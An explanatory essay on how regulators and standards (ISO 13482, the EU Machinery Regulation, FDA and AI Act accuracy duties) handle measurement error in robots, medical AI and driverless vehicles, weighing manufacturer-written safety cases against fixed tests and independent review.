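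The main international standard for household robots is ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a revision that will replace the 2014 edition. The revision covers physical contact between robots and people, but not industrial or medical robots. A 2024 draft, described in iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2024), sets no requirements for robots in road traffic, so it could not replace vehicle rules for a delivery vehicle. The standard treats wrong decisions by a robot as a hazard, but the manufacturer has to work out how large an error the robot can safely make in estimating a carton's weight or a person's distance.

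The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines, including risks from autonomous behaviour. They also need an outside assessment for some safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether this wording covers a network that stops learning before sale. The regulation also exempts household appliances that certain other EU laws cover, so the maker of a home robot first has to establish which law applies.

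Medical regulators expect manufacturers to know the error in their devices' measurements. In its 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging, the FDA asks manufacturers for the bias (systematic error) and precision (random error) of their measurements, and for information that helps users judge the uncertainty. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, it also asks for separate results for different groups of patients. Companies may depart from guidance, but they then have to convince the FDA in another way.

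Even these figures can hide a typical-value error. Software that pulls every estimate of tumour size towards 20 mm overestimates small tumours and underestimates large ones, and these errors can cancel to give an average bias of zero. A reviewer therefore has to ask for the bias at each size.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already requires measuring devices to be accurate enough for their purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy. Under the AI Act, manufacturers of medical AI that needs an outside assessment will also have to declare its accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, describe its performance for specific groups of people. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

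### Evidence or paperwork

A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to look for evidence that supports it. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that without independent review a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. It also considers comparing the vehicle with a hypothetical human driver insufficient without objective criteria. FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026) reports that an association of small trucking businesses similarly objected to a bill on automated vehicles because it would let driverless trucks operate without independent verification.

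In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, in effect relying on what usually happened in place of an inspection.

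Defenders reply that fixed tests are not yet a workable alternative. In Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026), policy analyst Marc Scribner argues that there is no agreement on a suitable performance standard for driverless vehicles or on how to test it. Scribner works for the Reason Foundation, which publishes the magazine and generally favours lighter regulation, but NHTSA's own plans support his point, since the agency has only just begun to fund research for such a standard.

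Fixed tests also have a particular weakness with typical-value errors. In a Consumer Reports survey, about 79% of US adults supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. If the test always used the same child dummy on the same scooter, developers could add that combination to their training data, and the vehicle could pass by recognising it. A safety case can cover many more situations, and Consumer Reports values the duty to update it as the software changes.

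The objection is strong when nobody outside the company checks the safety case, and much weaker when the case makes precise claims and an independent reviewer checks them. A claim that the perception system is "sufficiently robust" is almost impossible to disprove. But a single counterexample would disprove the claim that the system never estimates a speed of 7.2 km/h or less for a child moving at 10 km/h or more. The reviewer can look for one by choosing new combinations of height, speed and hiding place after the company has frozen the software version, and by examining the fleet's raw logs. If the reviewer finds one, the company has to improve the speed estimate, make the planner more cautious or restrict where and how fast the vehicle drives.
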